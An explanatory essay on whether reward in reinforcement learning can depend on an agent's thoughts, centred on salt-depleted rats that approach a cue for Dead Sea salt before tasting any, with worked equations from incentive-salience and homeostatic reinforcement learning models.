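# Can reward depend on what an agent is thinking?

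## What does it mean for a reward to depend on a thought?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how an agent can learn what to do from a stream of numerical scores called rewards. Part of the field grew out of the psychology of animal learning, and neuroscientists have since applied its equations to animals. In the usual version, the reward at any moment depends on the state of the world and the action the agent takes.

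Steven Byrnes, who studies the neuroscience of motivation for his work on the safety of future AI, proposed in *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020) that the reward in a brain can also depend on what the animal is imagining, expecting or planning. His main evidence was an experiment in which rats rushed toward a signal for disgustingly salty water as soon as injections made them crave salt, though they had never enjoyed anything that salty. He has since marked the post as deprecated, citing mistakes and confusions, and replaced it with *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024). There he still argues, more carefully, that innate circuits respond to what the animal expects, depending on what its body needs.

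Everyone knows that some thoughts are pleasant. Byrnes's claim is narrower than that, and stating it exactly takes some vocabulary.

### A rat and a lever

A hungry rat is in a cage with one lever. Pressing the lever releases a drop of sugar water at a spout. The *state* is the rat's situation (the lever is out, or a drop is waiting at the spout). The *action* is what the rat does, such as pressing, licking or grooming. The *reward function* is the rule that computes a number from its inputs, and the *reward signal* is that number, which the rat receives at each moment and learns from. Here the rule gives 1 for licking up the drop and 0 for anything else. Since it depends only on the state $s$ and the action $a$, we write it $r(s,a)$.

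The press itself earns 0, so a rat that went by the reward signal alone would have no reason to press. It also needs a *learned value* for each state, $V(s)$: its own estimate of the reward still to come from there. The rat improves these estimates with the *reward prediction error*,

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s),$$

where $s$ is the state it leaves, $s'$ the state it enters, and $\gamma$ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less. In words: the reward received plus the new learned value, minus the old one. After each step the rat moves $V(s)$ some fraction of the way in the direction of $\delta$.

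With $\gamma = 0.9$, a fraction of one half, and learned values that all start at 0, the press produces no error on the first trial. The drop produces an error of 1, which raises the value of "drop waiting" to 0.5. On the second trial the press produces an error of $0 + 0.9 \times 0.5 - 0 = 0.45$ before any sugar has arrived, and the value of "lever out" starts to rise. After many trials, "drop waiting" settles at 1 and "lever out" at 0.9. The drop then produces no error, while an empty spout produces an error of −1. Bursts and pauses in the activity of dopamine neurons follow this pattern closely enough that most neuroscientists who study reward learning accept the match.

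An agent that chooses by consulting stored values, or stored habits of action, is *model-free*. A *model-based* agent also has a *world model*, the learned part of it that predicts and imagines what happens, and it chooses by running that model forward. The two behave differently when the outcome of an action changes in value before the agent takes that action again. Suppose an experimenter gives the rat sugar water in a different cage and then makes it sick. Back at the lever, a model-free rat presses as eagerly as before, because the lever's stored value changes only when the rat presses it and experiences the result. A model-based rat can imagine pressing the lever and getting a drop of sugar water, give that drop its new, lower value, and decide not to press.

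In that last step, the planner needs some way to judge how much an imagined drop is worth. In this example it can use memory, because the rat has tasted sugar water and felt sick afterwards. A rat that imagines an outcome it has never found good has no such memory.

### Where the reward comes from

In the standard diagram of reinforcement learning, an agent sends actions to an environment, which sends back states and rewards. By convention, the environment includes everything the agent cannot change at will, even parts of its own body, such as an animal's muscles and sense organs. It also includes the computation of reward, even when that happens inside the animal's brain, because the reward defines the task and an agent that could rewrite it would have no task left. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, not of its knowledge, so an agent may know exactly how its rewards are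 computed.

Juechems and Summerfield point out in *Where does value come from?* that animals in their natural habitat aren't given points the way video game players are, and have no obvious channel for rewards apart from their ordinary senses. The taste of an apple is a sensory observation, and the animal has to work out for itself that the taste is good. Juechems and Summerfield call this the reward paradox.

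Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, had dealt with part of the difficulty by splitting the environment in two. The external environment is the world around the animal. The *internal environment* consists of systems inside the animal but outside the learning agent, including its muscles, its organs and the circuits that compute reward. The learning agent is therefore smaller than the animal. It makes decisions, which the muscles turn into movements, and it receives all of its reward signals from the internal environment. Sugar water is still a reward in the psychologist's sense, because it makes the animal come back for more, but the reward signal is something the brain produces when the animal tastes it. Singh and colleagues added that this change leaves the mathematics essentially the same.

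They wanted to use the redrawn picture in a dispute about curiosity and play. Psychologists distinguish extrinsic motivation, such as working for food, from intrinsic motivation, such as monkeys working for hours at mechanical puzzles without being given anything for it. The appeal of food depends on how full the animal is, and the appeal of a puzzle depends on there being a puzzle in the cage. So on the redrawn picture, the difference cannot be that the reward comes from outside in extrinsic motivation and from inside in intrinsic motivation.

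*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) likewise says that brains generate rewards internally, and lists this as one way they differ from conventional reinforcement learning, where reward is a fixed function of the environment. It suggests that higher areas of the cortex may learn to compute features of the world and pass them to dopamine neurons.

A reward computed inside the brain need not depend on thought, because where the brain computes a reward is separate from what goes into the computation. A brainstem circuit could compute reward only from sugar on the tongue, and that reward would be entirely internal but the same whatever the rat was thinking. The internal environment does remove an obstacle, because a reward function inside the head might take inputs from nearby circuits.

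### Four kinds of input

In the simplest case, reward depends only on the outside world. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, for example, eating a pellet earns points no matter who is playing or what mood they are in. A function of state and action, $r(s,a)$, is enough to describe this kind of reward.

Reward can also depend on *bodily state*, $b$, meaning a physiological condition such as hunger, thirst or lack of salt. One well-developed version starts from a setpoint, a desired condition of the body, and counts as reward any reduction in the distance to it. Juechems and Summerfield describe the idea with a map that has one axis for each need. If $\theta$ is the body's present position on the map, $\theta'$ its position after the animal has eaten or drunk, and $\theta^*$ the setpoint, then

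$$r = \lVert \theta^* - \theta \rVert - \lVert \theta^* - \theta' \rVert.$$

An animal that is one unit short of food and three units short of water stands $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$ from its setpoint. A unit of water brings it to $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$, for a reward of about 0.93. A unit of food brings it to 3, for a reward of about 0.16. The same meal is worth different amounts to different bodies, or to the same body an hour later. *Life-inspired Interoceptive Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous and Adaptive Agents* (2023) builds artificial agents on this principle, with reward that originates in the agent's internal states, and contrasts them with conventional models whose reward reads external states only. A shortage of sodium in the blood is internal to the animal, but it is not a thought. (The *feeling* of craving salt may well be one, since the world model can take such feelings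 as input.)

The state of the agent's knowledge is a different sort of input. Singh and colleagues trace the approach to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who suggested giving a learning agent a specially designed reward as an artificial counterpart of curiosity. A common form of such a curiosity bonus pays the agent in proportion to how badly its world model predicted what it would see next:

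$$r_{\text{curiosity}} = \beta \lVert \hat{o} - o \rVert^2,$$

with $\hat{o}$ the predicted observation, $o$ the actual one and $\beta$ a constant that sets the size of the bonus. This error concerns sights and sounds, and one should keep it apart from the reward prediction error $\delta$. A corridor pays well on the first visit and poorly on the twentieth, though neither the corridor nor the visitor's body has changed. Animals behave as though something of this kind were at work. Singh and colleagues cite findings that hungry rats will, under some conditions, explore an unfamiliar space rather than eat, and that rats will cross an electrified grid to reach a novel one. In artificial agents, Juechems and Summerfield note, such bonuses mostly supplement an external reward and so leave open where that reward comes from.

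A curiosity bonus depends on how wrong a prediction was, not on what it was about. A rat that wrongly expected sugar and a rat that wrongly expected a loud noise could receive the same bonus. Rewards based on comparing an outcome with a prior expectation come a little closer to depending on a thought's content. *Exploration Through Introspection* (2026) mentions work on "subjective reward functions" of this type. With such a reward, two drops of sugar water could be less rewarding to a rat that had expected three than to a rat that had expected one. But the expectation affects the reward only through comparison with an outcome that actually occurs.

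The remaining input is the content of a thought. A *thought*, in the sense needed here, is whatever content is active in the world model now, whether the animal is perceiving it, remembering it, imagining it or planning it. Call it $m$. *Thought-dependent reward* is then

$$r(s, a, b, m).$$

Byrnes's 2020 post supplies the example. He supposed an innate circuit with the rule that if the animal is imagining the taste of salt, and its body lacks salt, then the circuit sends a reward. Two rats can sit in identical cages in front of identical levers, equally short of salt, and receive different reward signals because one of them has salt in mind. Restore the body's salt and the difference disappears. (Byrnes later corrected the rule so that reward follows the *change* in how strongly the animal expects salt, a correction that has to do with daydreaming.)

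Thought-dependent reward is different from the learned values that planners in ordinary reinforcement learning attach to imagined states. A rat may find the thought of a lever attractive simply because the lever has led to reward before, so that attraction comes from past reward signals. Thought-dependent reward enters the equation as $r$, and it can be positive even for a thought that has only ever been associated with bad outcomes. Suppose training has given a learned value of −0.9 to a lever that signals a salty spray, and a value of −1 to the moment before the spray. If the thought of salt gives no reward, the step from the lever to that moment gives $\delta = 0 + 0.9 \times (-1) + 0.9 = 0$, and the rat, which expects something horrible, has no reason to revise that expectation. If the thought of salt now gives a reward of 1, the same step gives $\delta = 1$ before the rat has tasted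 any salt.

### Thoughts as states

An obvious reply is that thoughts are just more states. A *Markov decision process* is any problem that consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and rewards, where the present state contains everything about the past that is relevant to the future. We can combine the world, the body and the thought into one state $x = (s, b, m)$, and make each action a pair $u = (a, c)$, where $c$ is a choice about what to think next. Then $r(s,a,b,m)$ is an ordinary $r(x,u)$, and the standard theorems apply. The framework has always allowed a state to be entirely mental, such as being unsure where an object is, and an action to be a shift of attention.

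The reply is formally right, and the construction's worst fault is that it is unwieldy. A world model changes as the agent learns, so the same thought may lead to something different next month. To be exact, the state would also have to include the world model's parameters.

Language models that learn to reason before they answer prompted Hanna and Corrado (2025) to define a process of this kind in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*. They add thought states and thought actions to a standard decision process. At each step the agent either acts, which may change the world and earn reward, or thinks, which changes only its thought state and earns 0. They prove that the best possible policy never thinks. Thinking for $k$ steps before a good action discounts the value of what follows by a factor of $\gamma^k$, so the agent would do better to take that action at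 once.

Thinking can still help an agent that is not yet optimal. In one example, an agent moves among ten positions, with a goal at the far right, and has two thought states. At first, it walks away from the goal in one thought state and toward it in the other. After one round of improvement, it has learned to switch thoughts first and then walk to the goal. After ten rounds, it walks straight there without thinking.

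Hanna and Corrado define the reward for every thought as zero, so thinking can increase an agent's reward only by leading to better actions. If some thought had a positive reward, the proof would fail, because skipping that thought would lose reward. A decision process can therefore include thoughts as states whether or not its reward depends on them, so counting an animal's thoughts as states does not establish which is true of the animal.

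Counting thoughts as part of the environment puts them in the part of the problem that the field knows best how to describe. The claim that reward depends on thoughts is about the boundary between agent and environment. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) argues that questions about this boundary are hard even to pose, because researchers have a canonical mathematical model of an environment, the Markov decision process, but none of an agent. The paper calls this focus on environments the "environment spotlight".

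By the textbook convention, anything the agent can change at will is part of the agent, and a thought is a clear example. Yet in $r(s,a,b,m)$ the thought is an input to the reward function, which the same convention places outside the agent. A rat whose reward depends on thinking of sugar, rather than on finding it, seemingly has only to think. The rat never fully controls its thoughts, though, since the sight of a lever can bring salt to mind whether the rat likes it or not. Juechems and Summerfield raise the same problem of where to draw the line between agent and environment. They argue that hunger can be counted as part of the environment without much difficulty, but that a hamburger may also lose its value for someone nervous before an exam, or for a committed vegetarian, and it is harder to call moods and moral attitudes properties of the external world.

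Another problem is that the contents of an animal's world model aren't labeled. An engineer who writes a reward function for a video game knows where the score is stored in the computer's memory, but "salt is coming" has no such fixed address in an animal's world model. In the salt experiment, each rat learned an arbitrary link between lever and salt during training, so no genome could have specified beforehand which pattern of neural activity would represent that link.

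The labelling problem is less serious if more of the world model is innate. Byrnes assumes that the cortex learns its model more or less from scratch. He considers an opposing view, that the genome supplies ready-made modules for things such as food and navigation. He attributes this view to the psychologist Steven Pinker, but allows that he may be caricaturing it. A ready-made food module would make the labelling problem much less serious. Byrnes replies that the cortex looks much the same throughout, and that he cannot imagine how learned content would connect to innate modules. The second argument is weak, as he more or less admits.

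If nobody can label thoughts in advance, the reward function needs some mechanism for reading them, so the reward is $r(s,a,b,f(m))$, where $f(m)$ is whatever that mechanism extracts from the thought $m$. A nerve carries signals about real salt from the tongue, but there may be no equivalent for imagined salt. In Byrnes's 2024 post, the innate circuits have access to the learned model only through a limited set of predictions about the body. An animal might therefore be thirsty, know that an action leads to a drink, and still feel no pull toward the action, because the relevant part of the thought never reached the circuit that responds to thirst. One could look for such failures in behaviour, but an account that lists $m$ among the states and lets $r$ depend on all of it gives no reason to expect them.

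Byrnes thought a rival proposal could also produce the rats' behaviour, but he judged his own more plausible. He added in a parenthesis that we already know reward depends partly on what one is thinking, though he gave no evidence for this at that point.

With thought-dependent reward, the reward function takes the agent's current thought as an input, so a salt-deprived rat that thinks of salt immediately receives a real reward signal. With a reward-query channel, the reward function takes only the world and the body as inputs, but the rat's planner can submit an imagined state to the function and get back the reward that state would bring.

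## What did the salt experiments find?

Both mechanisms are meant to explain how rats behave when they run short of salt. Byrnes relied on an experiment from *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013), which used twelve rats that had probably never craved salt before.

### Sodium appetite

Animals need sodium, one of the two elements in table salt, to survive. Laboratory food contains plenty of it, so a laboratory rat may never run short, but wild animals do quite often. When this happens, two hormones rise in the blood. Aldosterone acts on neurons in and around the amygdala and in the hindbrain. Angiotensin II acts on the subfornical organ, a small structure that also helps to control thirst, and on parts of the forebrain. The animal starts to seek out salt, which is called *sodium appetite*. Curt Richter described it in 1936 in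 rats whose adrenal glands he had removed. They immediately began to drink more of a weak salt solution than of water.

Experimenters now usually deplete a rat's sodium by injection. Furosemide makes the kidneys flush sodium into the urine, and deoxycorticosterone is a hormone that acts much like aldosterone. A rat given both at night has a strong appetite for salt the next day.

Salt depletion changes how a rat reacts to the taste of salt as well as how much it drinks. Rats generally dislike seawater, which is about 3% salt, and at three times that concentration they gape, shake their heads and flail. Salt-depleted rats given the same solution mostly stick out their tongues and lick their paws, as rats otherwise do for sugar. *Ventral Pallidum Firing Codes Hedonic Reward* (Tindell and colleagues, 2006) used this reversal to test whether neurons track pleasure, since only the rat's liking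 for the taste changed, not the taste itself. In this literature, "liking" in quotation marks means the reaction that an observer can score. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) leaves open whether a conscious feeling goes with it.

In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019), Verharen and colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons in rats and found that salt suppressed licking in animals with normal sodium levels but provoked vigorous licking in depleted ones. They know of no other food that can be either a punishment or a reward depending on the state of the body. Hunger makes food more attractive, but the food is usually appealing to begin with. This difference makes salt unusually good for a clean experiment, but it also means that results with salt may not carry over to other appetites.

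The appetite for salt seems to need little or no learning. *Salt appetite consequent on sodium depletion in the suckling rat pup* reports that pups too young to be weaned took more of a 3% salt solution when they were sodium-depleted. Dehydrated pups showed the same increased appetite for solid salt, so they weren't simply thirsty. The pups' ability to pick out a salt solution and drink the right amount kept developing between 17 and 24 days of age. A rat may well be born with circuits that make salt good when sodium is low, though it still has to learn which lever gives salt.

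### Three levers that did nothing

Robinson and Berridge implanted a thin tube in each rat's mouth to deliver a 9% sodium chloride solution, the concentration found in the Dead Sea, because rats will rarely drink anything that salty. During training, a metal lever slid out of the wall together with a sound such as a tone, and then a pulse of the solution flowed into the rat's mouth. A different lever came out of the opposite wall with a different sound, followed by a 17% sugar solution. A third lever predicted nothing.

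The salt came whether the rat touched the lever, ignored it or ran to the other side of the cage. Psychologists call this kind of signal, which precedes an outcome whatever the animal does, a *Pavlovian cue*. A hungry rat might press a lever to get sugar water, but these rats could not get salt by approaching or pressing theirs.

Rats still approach such cues. Many nibble a lever that predicts food as though it were the food, while others go to where the food will arrive. Robinson and Berridge screened three-quarters of their rats beforehand, using sugar pellets and a separate lever, to see which type each rat was. A rat's type made no difference to the salt result.

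The rats learned quickly. They turned away from the salt lever when it appeared, and sometimes stayed pressed against the far wall. They went up to the sugar lever and nibbled it. Each rat had at least 50 pairings of lever and solution before the decisive test.

The rats were tested on days 11, 13 and 18. On day 11 they were in their normal state, which gave a baseline. They were injected the night before day 13, and by day 18 they had had five days of free access to salt to recover. The first half of each test used the levers alone, and the solutions returned in the second half.

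The salt had to be left out at first, because rats that tasted it could have discovered that it was now good and learned a new value for the lever in the ordinary way. A rat can also learn from the salt's absence. Suppose training has left the moment before the salt arrives with a learned value of −1. When no salt comes, the reward prediction error is $0 + 0 - (-1) = 1$, a pleasant surprise. If the rat moves its estimate halfway each time, the value goes to −0.5, then −0.25, and so on toward 0, but never above it. A rat that learned like this might gradually stop fleeing from the lever, but it would have no reason to want it.

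### The first time the lever appeared

On day 13 the rats, which had not tasted the salt solution since the injections, went to the salt lever the first time it came out. Within a few seconds they were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it, and they pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. After that first appearance, every rat stayed within 8 cm of the lever. One had gone to the slot in the wall before the lever emerged, presumably because the place had come to signal salt.

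The other two levers help rule out some simpler explanations. If the drugs had just made the rats more active, or more inclined to chew on metal, the rats should have chewed on the control lever, which predicted nothing, but they almost never approached it on any day. They didn't approach the sugar lever more often either, though this is weaker evidence because they had approached it frequently from the start and may have had little room to increase. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that training with the sugar lever may have helped by making levers in general something a rat could find attractive. Even so, the rats were attracted to the salt lever and not to the control lever.

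A lever for another nasty taste, such as quinine, would have helped show whether salt depletion made rats less wary of all unpleasant cues. If it did, the rats would have avoided the quinine lever less than before, but the experiment's three levers couldn't test this. Still, a general loss of wariness would at most have made the rats indifferent to the salt lever, so it can't explain why they gnawed it.

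Over 80% of the rats also made the facial movements of "liking", such as protruding their tongues, toward the end of the salt lever's presentation, even though their mouths were empty. This may be the experiment's most interesting observation for the question of thought-dependent reward, since one would expect it if the lever had brought the taste of salt to mind. It doesn't prove that the rats were imagining salt. Animals can acquire reflexes to a cue, as Pavlov's dogs did when they salivated, and on day 11 the same lever had made these rats gape as if in disgust. But we still need to explain how the reaction reversed before the salt returned.

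When the salt returned in the second half of the test, the rats' "liking" reactions were 40 times as frequent as on any earlier day and six times as frequent as their reactions to the lever alone. Disgust reactions fell to less than half their earlier level but did not disappear. That night the rats drank 20.67 ml of 3% salt solution in their home cages, compared with 2.67 ml in their normal state. (The paper calls this a 775% increase, but intake rose to about 775% of the normal amount.) Tasting the salt did not make the lever more attractive. Either the lever already had its full new value, or the rats were already approaching it about as much as they could.

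On day 18, with their sodium restored, the rats lost most of their interest in the lever. The paper's text describes a partial return to repulsion, while the caption to its main graph describes levels similar to those before depletion. Either result is hard to explain if the lever has a single stored value. That value should have gone up, because the rats' latest experiences of the lever had come with salt they liked, and they had not tasted the 9% solution since.

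### Which parts of the brain were active

Another 21 rats were in a study of brain activity. Many neurons make a protein called Fos after strong activity, so counting the neurons that contain it indicates roughly where the brain has recently been active. Of the three salt-depleted groups, one saw the salt lever but got no salt, one tasted 3% salt, and one got neither the lever nor salt. Rats in a normal state supplied the baseline. The table shows the increases in Fos over that baseline wherever Robinson and Berridge give a number in their text.

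| Region | Depleted, saw salt lever | Depleted, tasted salt | Depleted only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus accumbens, front of medial shell | 1,700% | over 550% | no figure |
| Nucleus accumbens, core | large, no figure | over 525% | over 500% |
| Ventral pallidum, front half | over 600% | over 262%, not significant | no figure |
| Ventral tegmental area | over 450% | no figure | no figure |
| Infralimbic cortex | over 550% | over 195%, not significant | over 250% |
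| Orbitofrontal cortex | over 333%, not significant | no figure | no figure |
| Lateral hypothalamus | no figure | no figure | over 300%, not significant |

Dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area influence a circuit that includes the nucleus accumbens and ventral pallidum. The lever and the depletion together activated this circuit more than depletion alone did. In the front of the accumbens shell, the lever was associated with more activity than the taste of salt was, although the rats in the tasting group got a solution only a third as strong as the one used in training.

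Robinson and Berridge attribute the pattern to a synergy between the cue and the bodily state, but the design doesn't quite establish that. None of the four groups, as they list them, saw the salt lever in a normal state, so there is no measure of the lever's effect by itself. Rats gnawing a lever differ in many ways from rats with no lever, and Fos builds up too slowly to distinguish the moment a lever becomes attractive from the activity that follows. The groups were also small, and the effect sizes deserve some caution. The paper reports the 1,700% rise in its results but increases of up to tenfold in its discussion.

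### Flavours, tones and compartments

Before the lever experiment, Fudim (1978) gave rats almond- and banana-flavoured solutions, one of them paired with salt, and later injected the rats with formalin to make them need sodium. They drank more of the flavour that had been paired with salt. Rescorla and Freberg reported a similar result. In 1989, Berridge and Schulkin used bitter and sour tastes, neither of which rats ordinarily prefer. When the rats were depleted of sodium, they accepted whichever taste had been mixed with salt. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009) explain in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* that in all these experiments the test drink contained no salt, and the rats had not tasted any since they became depleted.

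A rat could more easily confuse salt with another flavour than with a lever, though. If a rat has always tasted sourness and salt together, it may come to treat them as a single taste, and a salt-depleted rat might then drink the sour solution much as it would drink a salty one.

In a 2009 experiment, Tindell and colleagues trained rats to associate one tone with 9% salt, another with sugar, and a third with neither, and recorded from neurons in the ventral pallidum throughout. In the normal state, only the sugar tone produced much firing. After overnight injections of the same two drugs, the rats heard the tones without receiving salt or sugar. The salt tone now produced as much firing as the sugar tone, or more, while the responses to the other two tones didn't increase.

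Unlike Fos, these recordings show neurons responding to individual tones. They show less clearly whether the salt tone's value changed from negative to positive. A neuron can't fire less than zero times a second, and Zhang and colleagues, who include Tindell, point out that the firing could reflect a change from no attraction to strong attraction rather than from repulsion to attraction. The 2013 lever experiment is better evidence for the reversal, because the rats visibly fled from the cue before they pursued it.

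In the wild, the cue may be a place or a smell that leads to one. Robinson and Berridge mention a report that elephants in Kenya that have chewed salty rocks in a volcanic cave follow the smell of the volcano's smoke back to find more salt. Stouffer and White (2005), in *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats*, tested places as cues, using two adjoining compartments. On alternate days, rats drank salt solution in one compartment and water in the other. The experimenters then opened both compartments and removed the drinks. Salt-depleted rats preferred the compartment where they had drunk salt solution, while normal rats preferred the one where they had drunk water. When Stouffer and White reversed which rats were depleted, the preferences also reversed.

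Thirst could explain the result of the lever experiment, because furosemide removes water as well as sodium, and a thirsty rat might be drawn to any cue for a drink. This experiment addresses that problem by using water as the alternative. A rat that was merely thirsty would have had no reason to favour the salt compartment over the water compartment. The rats had learned where the salt was while they had plenty of sodium and little reason to care. Stouffer and White call this *latent learning*, which means learning a fact when there is no immediate use for it.

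In 2017 Chang and colleagues ran a later experiment with compartments to test which part of the brain the behaviour needs. They trained rats to expect sugar in one chamber and salt in another, depleted them of sodium with furosemide and a sodium-free diet, and let them explore both chambers with no sugar or salt present. Rats without silenced neurons spent more time in the salt chamber than before. This increase was smaller when the experimenters used light to silence neurons in the front and middle of the ventral pallidum, according to Neuronline's summary of the study, *Adaptive Behavior Without New Learning*. Silencing neurons in the back of the ventral pallidum had no effect.

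The rats with a silenced ventral pallidum still drank almost as much extra salt once it was available. So the brain can respond normally to salt in the mouth while its response to a cue for salt is impaired. Experiments on drinking had already implicated the amygdala, the lateral hypothalamus and the accumbens. Much less was known about how a depleted animal comes to look for salt it can't yet taste. Neuronline notes that this kind of behaviour has had little attention compared with reinforcement learning.

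The 2017 result partly replicates the earlier work, but not its most striking part, the change from violent dislike to gnawing. Most of the evidence for that change comes from the lever experiment. In the 2017 study, the salt solution was 3% and the rats drank it voluntarily in training, so it was merely less desirable than sugar. The team's senior member, Kyle Smith, had also worked on the 2009 recordings, and Berridge is an author of much of the Michigan research. But the experiments by Fudim and by Stouffer and White have no author in common with that group, so the basic finding, that a cue for salt becomes attractive before a depleted rat has tasted any, doesn't depend on one laboratory.

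### What the rats had to put together

Psychologists say an animal has *revalued* a cue or an action when it treats it differently after the outcome has become better or worse for the animal. Aldosterone and angiotensin II signalled to the rats' brains that sodium was low, but not which cue predicted salt. The rats had learned that the lever did from fifty or more pairings with the salty taste, all of them unpleasant. To revalue the lever, the brain had to combine this learned link with the hormonal signal by the time the rat set off toward it.

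Robinson and Berridge infer that the lever called up a memory of how the salt had tasted, rather than how good or bad it had been, and that the rats' current state made the remembered saltiness attractive. This fits the specificity of the result, but nobody measured the memory. The same behaviour would follow if the thought of salt directly produced a reward signal, or if a planner evaluated imagined salt with the true reward function. It would also follow if depletion made any cue linked to salt more attractive, without any imagining.

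The results also conflict with other experiments. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge earlier reports that newly depleted rats failed to perform actions that had once earned salt until they had tasted salt while depleted. They suggest that a distinct Pavlovian cue explains the difference. The title of *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* refers to a similar conflict with findings on thirst, in which rats pressed a lever for sugar water much more if they had previously drunk it while thirsty.

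The claim that the rats had never needed salt is based on what laboratory rats eat, not on a record of each animal's sodium since birth. Robinson and Berridge use this claim to rule out learning as an explanation. That argument would fail if the rats had ever been slightly short of salt and found that salty food tasted better than usual.

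## Can values learned from past rewards explain the rats?

A rat that stores a single learned value for the salt lever could not have behaved as these rats did. Suppose each pulse of salt gives the rat a reward of −1, the lever's value starts at 0, and after each pulse the rat moves that value a fifth of the way toward the reward it has just received. This fraction, here 0.2, is the *learning rate*. The value falls to −0.2 after one trial, −0.36 after two and −0.49 after three. After ten trials it is

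$$V = -(1 - 0.8^{10}) \approx -0.89,$$

and after the fifty or more pairings that the real rats had, it would be almost exactly −1.

The injections change the rat's hormones, but this formula doesn't include hormones. When the lever comes out the next day, its value is still −0.89, so the rat should run away. Only tasting the salt can make the value positive. If salt now gives a reward of +1, the first taste raises the value to −0.51, the second to −0.21 and the third to 0.03, so the rat would start to like the lever after three tastes. The real rats liked the lever before tasting any salt after the injections. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024) simulated a learner of this kind in *Reward Bases*, and it also kept treating the salt lever as bad after depletion.

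Two possible repairs don't fully explain the rats' behavior. Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier proposal that changes in bodily state make all of an animal's responses more or less vigorous. But a more vigorous rat with a value of −0.89 for the lever would run away faster. Another repair is to store a separate value for each combination of cue and bodily state. The rat had never seen the lever while short of salt, so the value for that combination would still be 0, its starting value. This could explain why the rat stopped fleeing, but not why it gnawed the lever. Bodily states also vary continuously, and as Millidge and colleagues point out, the rat would have to relearn its values for every level of need.

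### Adjusting the value on the spot

Zhang and colleagues proposed that the brain leaves the learned value alone and adjusts it for the body's present state whenever the cue appears. They call the adjusted value *incentive salience*, meaning how strongly a cue attracts the animal at that moment. Their formula is

$$\tilde V(s_t) = \tilde r(r_t, \kappa) + \gamma V(s_{t+1}),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward linked directly to the cue, and $\kappa$ is a positive number that stands for the bodily state. It equals 1 if the body is as it was during training, rises above 1 with appetite and falls below 1 with satiety. The adjustment $\tilde r$ comes in two versions. One multiplies, giving $\kappa r_t$, and the other adds, giving $r_t + \log \kappa$.

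Only the additive version can reverse a value's sign. If a lever is worth −0.89, nothing further follows it, and depletion raises $\kappa$ to 3, multiplication gives −2.68, so the depleted rat should fear the lever more than before. Addition gives −0.89 + 1.10 = 0.21, which makes the lever mildly attractive. Any $\kappa$ above about 2.4 would make the value positive. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, training left an unpleasant cue with a value of about −1.25. They then tried seven values of $\kappa$ from 0.1 to 5, and by their formula, only the two largest, 4 and 5, bring the cue above zero.

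Zhang and colleagues considered allowing $\kappa$ to be negative, which would let multiplication reverse the sign too, but rejected this because it also reverses the order of preference. Suppose three strengths of salt solution are worth −0.2, −0.5 and −0.9. Multiplying by −1 turns the solution that the rat hated most into its favourite. Adding 1.1 gives 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, so the mildest solution is still the best. They think animals keep the same order of preference when a whole family of tastes becomes better or worse. That seems right for a food that has made an animal sick, but less obvious for salt, since a rat that badly needs sodium gets more of it from a stronger solution.

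The multiplicative version does better when no value has to change sign. Zhang's group had trained rats with two cues in a row, followed by sugar, and recorded from the ventral pallidum. Neurons there normally responded most to the first cue, which was the earliest sign that sugar was coming. After amphetamine, or a month after a series of large doses, the responses shifted toward the second cue, starting the first time it was presented in the new state. The formula gives the first cue a value of $\gamma r$ and the second a value of $\kappa r$, so raising $\kappa$ strengthens only the second. This interpretation assumes that the first cue carries the most information and the second the most motivation, which the team acknowledges could be wrong. Still, the experiment suggests that a change in the brain's state can alter how motivating a cue is without new learning, and not only for salt.

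For salt itself the model has two weaknesses. A modeller has to decide in advance whether a cue will change sign, because that determines which version of the model to use. The model also doesn't explain how $\kappa$ finds the right cue. If depletion added 1.10 to everything, the control lever would go from 0 to 1.10 and become more attractive than the salt lever, yet the real rats ignored the control lever. Zhang and colleagues therefore make each $\kappa$ specific to an appetite and its own cues, but they leave the details of how this works to future models. A stored value of −0.89 doesn't identify the right cue, because salt, quinine or an electric shock could have produced the same number, so the rat must have some record that this lever goes with *salt*.

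### Reward as the repair of a shortage

Homeostatic reinforcement learning needs no separate equation for rewards that change sign. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) treat an outcome as rewarding because it meets a physiological need. They prove that, under this definition, seeking reward and keeping the body stable are the same objective. In the simplest case, sodium is the only axis on Juechems and Summerfield's map, and the reward is how much closer an outcome brings the animal to the setpoint.

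A dose of 2 moves a balanced rat from 0 to 2 units away from its setpoint, for a reward of −2. The same dose moves a rat that is 3 units short to 1 unit away, for a reward of +2. A rat that is 1 unit short overshoots by 1 unit, so its distance from the setpoint doesn't change and its reward is 0.

A real animal tastes sodium well before the sodium reaches its blood. In *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023) therefore have their simulated rats compute reward from an estimate of the dose, based on taste. The estimate starts at an innate value above zero, and the rats correct it as they learn how the drink changes their sodium level.

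They tuned the model to a ten-minute test in which sodium-depleted rats could drink either sodium chloride or potassium chloride, and potassium chloride made up only about a tenth of what they drank. In the tuned model, simulated rats drank lithium chloride about as readily as sodium chloride, as real rats do. Lithium chloride seems to taste like sodium to a rat but doesn't relieve a sodium shortage. The model also matched a decline in dopamine responses over ten infusions of salt into the mouth, as the shortage eased. The differences between simulated and measured dopamine were not statistically significant, but the measurements came from five rats, too few to detect any but a large difference.

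So the theory explains why the taste of salt becomes good, but it doesn't yet explain the rats' response to the lever. Suppose a balanced rat gets a reward of −2 on each of ten training trials, again with a learning rate of 0.2. The lever's value falls to −1.79. The injections then leave the rat 3 units short, so a dose of salt would now be worth +2. But the lever's stored value is still −1.79, because the rat has had no new dose to learn from. The rat would again need three tastes to bring the value above zero.

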